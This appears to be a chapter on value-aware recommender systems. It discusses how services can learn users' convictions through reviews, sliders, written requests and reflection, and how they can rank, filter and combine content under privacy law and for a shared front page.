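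*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment on Twitter that compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 users about each of a set of posts from their personalised feeds and from a plain feed of the accounts they followed, newest first. Users judged that 62% of the political posts in the personalised feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the plain feed, and that 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. They liked the personalised posts slightly better overall, but did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked.

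The researchers also re-ranked the posts by whether each user said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, though it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. A user may want to see an angry post while thinking that Twitter shouldn't promote it, so we can't infer her convictions even from these answers.

A team can spot the problem when users complain about videos they watched to the end, or tap "not interested" after a full view. If the team looks only at the viewing log, those recommendations will appear successful.

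### Guessing values from book reviews

What people write might reveal more than what they click. In *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Doting (2026) tested this on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. The data covered 17,673 users, 25,475 books and nearly 1.4 million English reviews, all from before the end of 2017.

Doting used a dictionary that assigns 1,080 English words to the ten values in an older version of Schwartz's model. To build a reader's profile, he joined all their reviews into one text, counted the words for each value and calculated each value's share of the total. He then subtracted the average share, so a positive score meant the reader used words for that value more often than for the average value. He built a profile for each list of recommended books in the same way, from the books' descriptions.

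He compared the two profiles using Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. Ten values make 45 pairs, and the reader and the book list may rank each pair in the same order or in opposite orders. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by 45. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The four ordinary recommenders averaged 0.24, which corresponds to about 28 pairs in the same order and 17 reversed, and which Doting calls weak agreement.

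He then gave the recommenders the readers' profiles as an extra input. Accuracy in the table means how good each system was at putting books in its top ten that the reader later rated four or five stars.

| Recommender | Tau without profiles | Tau with profiles | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN, which finds similar readers | 0.27 | 0.33 | −46% |
| BPRMF, which learns hidden traits of readers and books | 0.27 | 0.35 | −5% |
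| BPRMF, with equal training | 0.34 | 0.35 | −1% |
| DeepFM, which combines many features | 0.13 | 0.13 | −44% |
| SASRec, which uses the order of past reading | 0.29 | 0.33 | −30% |

BPRMF has two rows because its first comparison was unfair. The ordinary version trained for 20 passes through the data and the version with profiles for 70. When both ran for 70, the gain from adding profiles fell from 31% to 4.9%. Longer training alone had improved the match by about 0.07, while the profiles added less than 0.02. DeepFM did slightly worse with profiles, but it was already a poor recommender, suggesting the same few books to most readers.

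Even the weak match may have little to do with personalisation. Doting found two groups of readers, and both ranked self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and benevolence (caring for people close to them) among their top three values and tradition last. The average recommendation list also had benevolence near the top and tradition at the bottom. The tau between that list and the group's average profile is about 0.33 for one group and 0.29 for the other. A service that sent every reader the same typical list might therefore have done nearly as well.

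The word counts are also doubtful. In one of the thesis's examples, a reviewer uses the word "budding" and adds "god, i hate that i just used that word". The dictionary counts "god" as a sign of tradition, as it would in a prayer. It also counts "shyness" and "familiar" as signs of conformity. Because the review contains only seven value words, those two are enough to make conformity the reviewer's top value.

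In earlier research, the dictionary's scores correlated moderately with people's own accounts of their values for seven of the ten values, but not for security, conformity or power. When Doting compared the same people's poetry reviews in different years, the correlations averaged 0.08, compared with 0.32 in the original research. The correlations were similar to the original ones only among people who had written at least four reviews a year.

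Doting concludes that the dictionary works for book reviews. The dictionary may be good enough for comparing large groups, but designers shouldn't use it to decide that a particular reader is devout. A language model could distinguish an oath from a prayer, but designers would still have to check its predictions against what the reviewers say they believe.

### Ratings and buttons

Unlike a completed view, a rating shows whether someone liked an item, but it doesn't show whether they share its values. A reader can give five stars to a novel narrated by a murderer, and a parent can give two stars to a dull sermon she agrees with. Few people rate things at all, as Doting notes, so most recommenders rely on behaviour instead.

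The "not interested" button records an objection but not the reason for it. The parent and the vegan may both tap it on a hunting film, the parent because of the swearing and the vegan because deer are killed. A collaborative filter may then treat them as having similar tastes and recommend the parent's favourite barbecue show to the vegan. If users keep tapping the button on the same kind of video, the system has probably misidentified their objection.

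Services can ask users why they do or don't want a recommendation. In October 2026, Facebook began to follow some taps on "Interested" or "Not interested" with questions about what the user liked or disliked, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). For convictions, the useful options would be "This bores me", "I don't want to see this" and "I think it's wrong to recommend this to anyone". The last answer should go to whoever writes the common rules.

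The effect of a tap can also be temporary. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced these buttons as "Show more" and "Show less". Social Media Today reported that when Meta added similar buttons to Reels, its short videos, the company said a tap would change the ranking score of that video and others like it only temporarily. That suits someone who is tired of football this week, but someone who tells Facebook she objects to pornography probably doesn't expect to have to repeat it.

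### Questionnaires and sliders

People can state directly what matters to them in value questionnaires such as Schwartz's, and a service could use a short version. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers subtract each person's average rating before comparing people.

People who share values can hold opposite convictions, so a team should test its questionnaire by also asking users to sort ten films into those the service should and shouldn't recommend. If people who report nearly the same values sort the films very differently, the questionnaire isn't measuring what the service needs. People may also answer as the person they would like to be. A team might notice this when someone who claims to value tolerance asks it to remove every film about another religion.

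Sliders ask for less and take effect immediately. MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, is a good example from 2026. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown, built it, and it had more than 60,000 daily users by September, according to DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. The first group of sliders sets where posts come from:

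- accounts the user follows
- posts that those accounts liked
- authors and topics the user has liked before
- popular posts from the whole network

Raising one of these settings lowers the others, so users have to decide what matters most to them and can't call everything important. A second group of settings controls how much the ranking favours posts that are "engaging" (likely to get a like, share or comment) or "constructive", and how much politics to include.

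Users can see every stage of MySky's ranking, which few large platforms allow, but none of these sliders lets them express a conviction such as opposition to animal farming. The "constructive" slider comes closest, but its meaning depends on how MySky scores posts. An angry exposé of a slaughterhouse might score badly even if a vegan user finds it highly constructive. Researchers have also tried sliders for Schwartz's values, which cover more of what people care about but still don't let users indicate whether they think bullfighting is wrong.

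A slider has clearly failed if a user moves it to its limit and still gets what she was trying to avoid. When almost no one uses the sliders, the reason is harder to find, because people may be satisfied, confused or unaware that the sliders exist.

### Requests in the user's own words

Users can give exceptions and reasons in a written request that they can't express with a slider. A vegan could write, "Show me investigations of farms, but nothing that treats killing animals as entertainment." This distinguishes two kinds of video that might share the label "animals".

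Several of Meta's apps now let users request changes to their feeds. The Facebook update of October 13, 2026 lets people add or remove topics, or describe what they want in a chat box. It covers the main feed and Reels, and Hutchinson reports that the system responds immediately. Instagram has a similar control called Your Algorithm. On Threads, Meta's text-based app, users can make requests in public posts through a feature called Dear Algo.

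These controls became possible partly because language models can describe what a recommender has learned. Instagram explains, in a statement reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, that its ranking systems have long represented content as coordinates on a kind of map, with similar things close together. Language models can now give a cluster on that map a name, such as "men's fashion", which users can then keep or reject.

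Whether the controls can handle an ethical request depends on what the user asks for. Someone who objects to nudity can try to remove it as a topic without explaining why. The vegan's sentence is harder to act on, because a system that turns it into "less about animals" will remove the investigations too. Today's language models can distinguish a bullfight from a report condemning one, but this only helps if the platform has them examine the videos as well as the topic labels. Facebook's chat box will let him type the sentence, but Meta presents the feature as a way to see more or less of something, which falls well short of promising to follow a moral rule.

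These controls can't carry out a request such as "Stop promoting bullfights to anyone". Meta's *User Control* describes the controls as ways to shape "your own personal experience". A platform could still count such requests and pass them to the staff who write its rules. If it does, it should tell the user.

Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes a test of Instagram's control that shows two other limits. When the reporter added "snowboarding", the first video labelled with that topic was about skiing. That mistake is harmless, but a similar one could show a child a slaughterhouse film. The reporter also asked to see fewer "ads" and got an error message. So even a free-text box may exclude some requests, and users can't tell from the box which ones.

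A service can catch many misunderstandings by repeating the request in its own words and showing three videos it would hide and three it would keep. If a vegan sees a farm investigation among the hidden videos, he can correct the rule before the service applies it.

### When behaviour contradicts a request

Suppose the vegan asks for no meat recipes, then watches a steak video to the end because his brother sent it. On Facebook, the video could weaken his request. Trattner reports that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, so the system weighs a request against other evidence. Users therefore can't know how long their instructions will last. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Requests to Dear Algo last three days, and PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta's examples were about passing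 interests, such as wanting more posts during a live basketball game.

A service that quietly overrides a user's request because of what he watched is assuming that his behaviour shows what he really wants, and that assumption can be very wrong, as in the bullfight example. There is still a case for considering behaviour, because people change their minds, forget old settings and sometimes make requests that are broader than they intended. Someone who banned all political videos in a bad week may miss them a month later.

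Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while a vaguer "show less" can adapt. That seems right for convictions, but if the vegan starts searching for steak recipes every week, the service can ask whether his request still stands. It should not ask because of a video that autoplayed or that his brother sent.

Anyone can test whether a platform keeps following a user's request. A tester opens a new account, watches cooking videos, asks for no meat recipes and then watches one. If meat recipes made up 12 of every 100 recommendations before the request, 2 the day after and 9 a month later, the request has lost most of its effect. On a second account, the tester does the same but never watches a meat recipe after making the request. If the recipes come back only on the first account, the platform let behaviour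 override the request.

Two articles of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, regulate recommenders, but neither requires a platform to honour a user's request for any particular length of time. Article 27 requires covered platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. In 2025 the European Commission recommended that feedback from minors should have swift, direct and lasting effects, but its guidelines are voluntary.

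### Judgements made after reflection

Even a carefully written request may be a first reaction. To learn what someone believes after some thought, a service has to give them time, information and difficult cases to consider. One way to do this is the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person goes back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either until they fit together.

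A vegan user might begin with the rule "Never recommend animals being killed". The service could then ask whether he would allow it to recommend a lion hunting a zebra, a fisherman explaining his trade, an undercover film from a slaughterhouse, or a bullfight. If he would allow the lion and the undercover film, his rule was too broad, and he might change it to "Never present killing animals as entertainment". The service could show him the best argument from someone who disagrees and ask again two weeks later.

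Testing whether users keep a belief after considering difficult examples and objections comes closest, of all the methods, to finding a conviction. The results still depend on who chooses the examples and arguments. A designer who shows users only cruel farms will get different answers from one who shows them only farms that treat animals well. If users' answers change with the order of the examples, or reverse within two weeks, the exercise has probably recorded a passing impression.

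Few users will do this for a video service, and those who do will probably be unusual. A team could still use it with a few hundred people to check the simpler methods, by measuring how often each person's clicks, questionnaire or written request would have predicted their final judgements about the same films. If clicks are little better than chance at predicting which films parents think unfit for children, the team should stop using them for that purpose.

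### What a record of convictions gives away

A service that learns a user's convictions holds a record that could hurt her. An employer, a hostile government or a relative could use it to find out her religion, politics or sexual orientation.

Users may reveal more than they intend. A Dear Algo request on Threads is public, so other people can see when a user asks for fewer posts from churches. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 of that year it would also use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and ads. Milano and colleagues warn that users may not know what a system infers about them, and that an outsider who sees someone's recommendations may be able to draw sensitive conclusions about that person. Withholding information doesn't fully protect users, because collaborative filtering can build a fairly accurate profile of a person from the behaviour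 of similar users.

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, as well as data about health and sexual orientation. A company may not process these data unless one of the listed exceptions applies. For a recommender, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which means the user has clearly agreed to this use of this kind of data. General terms of service that mention "personalisation" are unlikely to be enough. Users can withdraw their consent, and the company must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.

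A company can't avoid Article 9 by saying that it only inferred a user's convictions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, in a case where the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court held that records of visits to websites and apps can fall under the article if they reveal such information, whether or not the information is correct. An inferred score for "devout" would therefore probably need the same protection as a statement of faith. Ethical veganism may well count as a philosophical belief, but a mere dislike of steak does not. The Digital Services Act separately bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with these categories of data, so a company should keep its records of convictions away from its advertising system.

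Storing a user's convictions on her own device reduces the risk. The service sends her phone 500 labelled candidates, and the phone removes those that break her rules and ranks the rest. The company's servers never receive these rules, so nobody can steal them from there. However, the company can still see what she plays, and could eventually notice that she never plays anything blasphemous. Anyone who picks up the phone may also find her settings, which is a serious problem for a gay teenager whose parents check it. Milano and colleagues describe two related protections, which are encryption and the use of separate, decentralised databases to limit how much a leak can expose.

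Coarse settings also protect privacy, because people with different convictions choose them. Imagine 1,000 users, 400 of them religious. If half of the religious users and 1% of the others turn on a filter for blasphemy, the filter will have 206 users. About 97% of them will be religious, so anyone who sees the setting can be almost sure that the user is religious. Suppose the service instead offers only a general strict mode, which 220 religious users and 180 others choose. Only 55% of its users are religious, so the setting reveals much less.

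Strict mode protects the parent's privacy but filters less exactly. If she only wants to avoid blasphemy, it may also hide a war documentary she would gladly let her teenager watch. The service could offer both strict mode, as a simple switch, and an exact filter stored only on her device, and tell her what each would reveal before she chooses.

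## How to rank items by a user's own values

Once the parent has told the video service that she objects to blasphemy, the service can remove blasphemous videos from her recommendations or rank them lower. Early research on ethical recommendations focused on removing items.

### Ethical filters

The regional database of norms that Souali, El Afia and Faizi proposed would remove items based on where a user lived, regardless of her beliefs. Milano and colleagues point out that most other early proposals let users set the standards themselves. They also warn that a government could use an ethical filter to hide politically sensitive material from citizens, and a single list for a whole region would make that easy.

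Tang and Winoto (2016), in *I should not recommend it to you even if you will like it*, describe a recommender with a filter that the user adjusts. An ordinary recommender first picks items she will probably like, and the filter then removes those she thinks it wrong to recommend. A conviction differs from a preference in that she may like an item and still think it wrong to recommend.

Tang and Winoto asked 111 people how appropriate it would be to recommend films, books and games with potentially harmful content to teenagers and to adult couples. Participants applied ethical standards and objected to some kinds of content more than others, and their judgements differed greatly by gender. The experiment gives a reason to build such a filter but doesn't show how well one would work. It also suggests that a filter should take into account who is watching, since the parent may accept a war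 film for herself and her husband but not for her son.

### When to remove an item and when to lower it

Ranking a video lower doesn't remove it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, each with ten posts, and asked which posts they would like to read. They showed the same posts in different positions to different people. Moving a post from first place to between sixth and tenth cut the odds that people chose it by about 40%. If 20% of viewers would choose a blasphemous comedy at the top, about 13% would still choose it further down. Moving it to three-hundredth place would have a larger effect, but a child who scrolls long enough will still see it.

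The service should therefore remove an item if the user thinks any exposure to it is wrong, or if seeing it once could do serious harm. Ranking an item lower is better when the user wants less of something but doesn't mind it now and then, such as celebrity gossip. It is also safer when the labels are unreliable, because a user can still come across a video that was lowered by mistake, but she won't know about one that was removed by mistake unless the service lets her look through the removed items.

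A filter also needs a cut-off. Suppose a model scores 1,000 videos for blasphemy from 0 to 6, and the parent would call 50 of them blasphemous. Removing every video that scores 2 or more might remove 48 of the 50, along with 100 harmless videos. Removing only those that score 5 or 6 might remove 30 of the 50 and five harmless ones. She might well want the lower cut-off on her children's profile and the higher one on her own.

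### Scoring posts on 19 values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, developed a way to raise and lower posts by the values they express, and tested it on people's own X feeds. It uses the 19 values in Schwartz's model and works as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads a post's text, its images and the descriptions of any links. It also gets definitions of the 19 values and two posts that the researchers scored by hand.
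2. It scores the post on each value from 0, meaning that the post doesn't support the value, to 6, meaning that it strongly reflects it.
3. The user sets value weights between −1 and 1. A positive weight raises posts that express the value, a negative weight lowers them, and 0 leaves the value out.
4. The system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.
5. It sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest. Posts with equal totals stay in the order X had put them in.

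The formula has the same form as X's own, with values in place of predicted likes and replies.

This example uses three posts and only three values: caring, tradition and excitement (which Schwartz calls stimulation). The parent wants caring, some tradition and less excitement, so her weights are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, in that order. The vegan likes excitement and is tired of appeals to tradition, so his weights are 0.25, −0.5 and 1.

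| Post | Caring | Tradition | Stimulation | Parent's score | Vegan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, a volunteer describes a mountain rescue | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| P2, a family prepares a religious feast | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | −2.25 |
| P3, a skydiving clip | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 | 6 |

For the parent, the rescue scores 4 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 2 × −0.5 = 3. She sees the feast first, then the rescue, then the skydiving, while the vegan sees the skydiving first and the feast last. The parent's top two scores are close. In one of the experiments the sliders moved in steps of 0.25, and if she lowered tradition by one step, the feast would score 2.25 and fall below the rescue.

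A sum also favours posts that express many values. If a user has given five values a weight of 1, a post that scores 2 on each gets 10 points, while one that strongly expresses only one of them gets 6. A recipe might get 0 and rank below both, even if the user opened the app to find something to cook. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-ranked people's feeds, values generally became more common at the top because posts that expressed more of them moved up.

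### Can people recognise their own values in a feed?

The first experiment had 141 American participants. Each filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, then saw two feeds of 20 posts side by side. One feed used X's order, and the other ranked the same pool of about 270 posts by a single value the participant had rated highly. Participants had to say which feed contained more content reflecting that value. They did this four times, with different values.

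Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. About 37% got all four right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. They recognised some values much more often than others, with caring at 90% and freedom of action at 62%. They did no better than chance at recognising avoiding upsetting others, although only 17 people had to look for that value.

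In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on the group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. They then had to pick out the feed that followed their settings. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Among the people who had moved more than one, the number of sliders made no clear difference.

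These percentages include lucky guesses. If people who didn't recognise their feed picked one of the two at random, those with one slider recognised theirs in about 45% of trials, and those with several in only 23%. The task may be hard partly because X's order already reflects some of what users value. In a follow-up, the researchers compared the value-ranked feed with a random shuffle of the same posts, and people who could move all 19 sliders were right 69.4% of the time, up from 61.0% against X's order.

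Users' ability to recognise their feeds shows that the labelling, weighting and sorting preserve some of what they asked for, even though a mistake at any step might have reduced the feed to noise. But the vegan might correctly identify a feed full of earnest posts about caring and still find it unbearable. He might also recognise a feed as the one with more posts about tradition even if half of them make fun of it. The participants used the system for one session, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their settings for a month or soon gone back to X's feed.

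### What people did with the sliders

Forty-seven participants could move every slider. Their settings were loosely correlated with their questionnaire answers, at 0.39 on average, so a person's answers explained only about 15% of the variation among that person's slider settings.

Thirteen other people explained their choices aloud as they made them, which helps to show why. One wanted posts about AI and raised the achievement slider to get them. Another cared about nature but lowered its slider because he thought that people on Twitter would only amplify the worst of any discussion of it. A service that set his sliders from a questionnaire about his convictions would have given him a feed he didn't want, and one that inferred his convictions from his sliders would have concluded that he didn't care about nature.

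The order of posts in the re-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. Kendall's tau between the two averaged 0.06, which means that about 53 of every 100 pairs of posts came in the same order, compared with 50 for a random shuffle. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes a little too far, because their score ignores engagement and so could easily produce an unrelated order even for someone who was happy with X's feed. X had also already selected every post in the pool.

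The researchers also measured which values were prominent in X's feeds, counting posts near the top more heavily. Values concerning oneself averaged 4.14, and those concerning other people or society averaged 1.55. Pleasure and excitement were the most prominent. This fits the common complaint that ranking by engagement favours self-centred content, but the researchers had no sample of unranked posts for comparison, and people may simply post a lot about having fun. The changes participants made are more informative. When they set the weights, the values of caring for people and nature gained 4.47 points on average, while power, wealth and other forms of self-enhancement gained 1.27.

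### How value labels go wrong

Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) labelled posts and comments from 11,616 Reddit forums for *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, and found that the forum for atheists was one of those where tradition came up most. A recommender that treated every post about tradition as support for it would recommend that forum to the parent. Borenstein and colleagues therefore trained one model to detect whether a text concerns a value and another to classify whether the text is for or against it. The second task is hard even for people, and their two annotators agreed only moderately until they had discussed the cases.

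The scale from 0 to 6 measures support but not opposition, so a post that mocks tradition gets 0, the same as one that has nothing to do with it. Suppose a user has set tradition to 1 and stimulation to 0.5, and a comedian's clip mocking church weddings gets 0 for tradition and 5 for stimulation. The clip scores 2.5 and ranks above the apple pie. On a scale from −6 to 6, it might get −5 for tradition, which would bring its total to −2.5 and rank it below the pie.

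Negative scores cause trouble when a user sets his weight for tradition to −1. A clip that criticizes religious tradition and scores −5 would then gain 5 points in his ranking. He may enjoy the clip, or he may have wanted to see less about religion from either side. To tell these wishes apart, the service needs two labels for each post, one for how much it is about tradition and one for its attitude toward tradition.

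The model also needs enough of the item to judge it. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested ways to detect values in single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Providing the whole document helped smaller models trained for the task but did not consistently help general-purpose LLMs. Short notes on how to tell similar values apart helped more reliably. A team that labels films should probably write such notes, for example on how a film about feeding one's own family differs from one about world hunger.

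Models often confuse these two values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, asking which of Schwartz's ten original values each text expressed. The models' first choice was right 68.3% of the time. They mistook concern for all people and nature for kindness to people close by in 29.5% of the texts about concern for all, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9% of the texts about kindness. If the liberal raises equality, a model that makes this error may classify much of what he wants as charity.

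The test was hard because the models got no definitions of the values, and two human annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts. Each model also had its own pattern of mistakes. One labeled universal concern as kindness in 80% of cases. These differences are more awkward for designers, because if a company changes its model to save money, its users' feeds may change even if they haven't adjusted their sliders.

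### Whose reading of a post counts

Some of these mistakes may not be mistakes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans score 5,211 posts from X. Everyone who scored a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it strongly expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across all posts, the correlation between two people's scores averaged only 0.201. This measure is harsh because most scores are 0 and a small difference can upset the order, but it is useful for comparing methods:

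| Whose scores a person's own scores are compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who scored the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person's answers to 25 questions | 0.334 |

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked their labels against the same collection of posts and found that GPT-4o usually came closer to the average score than a single person did. That is good enough if the aim is to match the average reader, but this feed is for the parent, who may see disrespect where the average reader sees a joke. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A service could ask her to score a few posts first, as Epstein and colleagues did, though few people will answer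 25 questions to get a better feed.

The people who scored the posts all lived in the United States. If a film shows a daughter giving up a job abroad because her father asks her to, viewers in one country might see respect and devotion to family, while viewers in another might see a woman losing her freedom. A label that matches the American average is little evidence of how people in Ghana would read the film. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their model may favour Western values, and add that this is hard to check because no objectively correct labels exist.

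Labels also depend on which model assigns them and who wrote the text. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and GPT-4o drew from stories. GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's ten values in 35.9% of the morals written by people, while Google's Gemini found none in 4.8%. For the morals written by GPT-4o, the figures were 2.6% and 0.1%. If the same holds for posts, ranking by values would favour text written by AI, because it states its values more plainly than text written by people.

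### Shared values, opposite convictions

Even perfect labels wouldn't reveal a user's view on abortion. A post by a nurse who defends a woman's right to end a pregnancy and a post by a nurse who wants to protect the unborn might both deserve a 5 for caring. If a user has set caring to 1 and everything else to 0, the two posts get equal scores. Ties keep X's order, so predicted engagement determines which post she sees first.

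Similarly, if the vegan gives more weight to preserving nature, the closest value available, he may get a film about hunters who restore wetlands so they have more ducks to shoot.

Offering users more values to choose from helps a bit. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that re-ranks X with the same kind of weighted sum, using 78 values from six lists. Ten of 12 people interviewed preferred the full library to a single list. In a larger experiment, people with only one list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. The second group may have found values that fitted them better, such as compassion or broadmindedness. Some participants still found values missing, including "queerness" and "ally-ship".

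None of the 78 values covers whether abortion is wrong, and adding more sliders makes it harder for a user to see what each one does. For the few convictions that matter most to her, the service can use custom labels. The user describes what she objects to in her own words, and the model scores each item against her description. She can then filter items by that label.

### Prohibitions that no score can outweigh

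The vegan might instead add his own label to the weighted sum, but the result would disappoint him. Suppose a bullfight clip gets 0 for caring, 4 for tradition and 6 for stimulation. With his weights, it scores 0 − 2 + 6 = 4, which puts it second, behind the skydiving. He then adds a label for "presents killing animals as entertainment" with the lowest possible weight, −1. The clip gets the maximum of 6 on this label, so its total falls to 4 − 6 = −2, which is still above the −2.25 for the family preparing a religious feast.

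In a weighted sum, enough excitement can outweigh any objection. But many people have some convictions that they won't trade off this way, like the parent, who doesn't think a film can be funny enough to make blasphemy acceptable.

A large enough penalty would solve this. With 19 values and weights between −1 and 1, the totals of two items can differ by at most 19 × 6 = 114 points, so subtracting 115 from every bullfight's total would rank all the bullfights below everything else. The penalty would then work like a filter, except that the vegan would still reach the bullfights if he scrolled to the end.

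Weighted sums also can't handle conditions. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to see caring and the safety of society, but only in political posts. The parent might accept graphic violence in a film that condemns it but not in one that glorifies it. A filter can follow a rule containing "unless" or "only if", but a fixed weight on violence applies equally to both films.

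### Combining a filter with weights

The simplest solution is to let a filter handle what the user rules out and let weights order the rest. The service applies its common rules first, then the user's filter, then her weights. For the vegan, with a documentary against bullfighting added to the list, this gives:

| Item | "Killing animals as entertainment" (0–6) | Value score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
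| Skydiving clip | 0 | 6 | First |
| Bullfight clip | 6 | 4 | Removed |
| Mountain rescue | 0 | 3 | Second |
| Documentary against bullfighting | 0 | 2.25 | Third |
| Family preparing a feast | 0 | −2.25 | Fourth |

The documentary stays in because the label is about how a film presents the killing.

The hard cases are in the middle of the scale. A video of a fishing contest, for example, might get a 3. The service could hide it behind a short note and ask the vegan once whether his rule covers fishing. The service should also score such items more than once. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a setting that lets its answers vary, so an item near the cut-off could pass once and fail the next time. This inconsistency matters little when a value is only a weight in the ranking, but a good deal when it is a prohibition.

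Both parts depend on what the service has gathered beforehand. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could only reorder posts that X had already selected, so raising the achievement slider did nothing when none of those posts expressed achievement. A video service that gathers candidates by viewing history may find 500 comedies and no sermons for the parent. It should choose some candidates by the values she has raised, and gather enough candidates to fill her screen after her filter removes some.

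Some requests concern the whole list, so a service can't meet them by scoring items one at a time. For instance, a user may want at least two films in every ten to come from outside her own country. Columbia Business School describes a test in which algorithms ranked 1,000 films to please a user as much as possible while meeting set conditions on genre, release date and ethical matters, such as including a gay character. Computing the best possible list each time is slow, but a faster method that predicts the answer produced rankings of nearly the same quality. A service could use the same approach for conditions that users choose themselves.

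Engagement can stay in the formula as one more weight. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues left it out because X had already selected the posts in their study for engagement, but they expect companies would want to keep it. A company that keeps it should show users that weight next to the others. A parent who has set the weight on tradition to 1 would want to know if predicted clicks count for ten times as much.

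## How to make one ranking for people who disagree

Value weights let the parent and the vegan put the same videos in different orders. But some lists have to be the same for everyone. A trending list tells people what others are watching, so it would mislead them if each user saw a different one. If a service ordered the comments under a film separately for each reader, people would argue without having read the same objections. A front page for visitors who haven't logged in has to suit all of them. A new user's first feed has to suit any new user, since the service knows nothing about her yet. Defaults create a shared ranking too, because everyone who never opens the settings gets the same weights.

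### Four rules for one front page

Suppose the video service has to fill its front page, and 60% of its users are secular, 30% are religious and 10% oppose animal farming. In reality these groups overlap, but treating them as separate makes the arithmetic easier. The service asks people in each group whether it should recommend each of four programmes to everyone. The table gives the share of each group that says yes.

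| Programme | Secular (60%) | Religious (30%) | Against animal farming (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, a comedy about a priest who runs a barbecue stall | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| X, a documentary about a mountain rescue team | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Y, a film about a pilgrimage | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Z, an investigation of a slaughterhouse | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The service could rank by **highest average approval**, counting every user equally. W scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61 and X scores 0.59, so W comes first by a margin of 20 users in every 1,000. Counting everyone equally is hard to object to, but here it gives the top place to a programme that four in five religious users don't approve of. If the service has ten comedies like W, they will fill the whole page every day under this rule.

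A second rule ranks each programme by its approval in the **least satisfied group**. X's lowest approval is 0.5, while the other three programmes each have a group at 0.1, so X comes first. The rule resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which judges inequalities by how the worst-off people fare, although Rawls was writing about things like income, not films. Its weakness is that it ignores group size. W and Z have the same three approval figures in a different order, so they tie, even though W has two and a half times as many supporters. Fifty people who approved only of their own favourite could put it first, unless the service set a minimum group size.

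**Bridging-based ranking** favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, distinguishes systems that start from a given list of groups from those that learn the groups from the data. If the service lists all three groups and takes the lowest approval, bridging is the same as the least-satisfied rule. But systems often measure only one division. If ours measures only the division between secular and religious users, and scores each programme by the lower of those two groups' approvals, X gets 0.6, W gets 0.2, and Y and Z get 0.1. X still wins, but the ranking no longer takes the third group's opinions into account.

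The last rule gives each group a **proportional share** of the page. With ten places, secular users get six programmes like W, religious users three like Y, and opponents of animal farming one like Z. X gets no place because it is nobody's favourite.

| Rule | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Least satisfied group | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bridging between the two largest groups | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
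| Proportional shares of ten places | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

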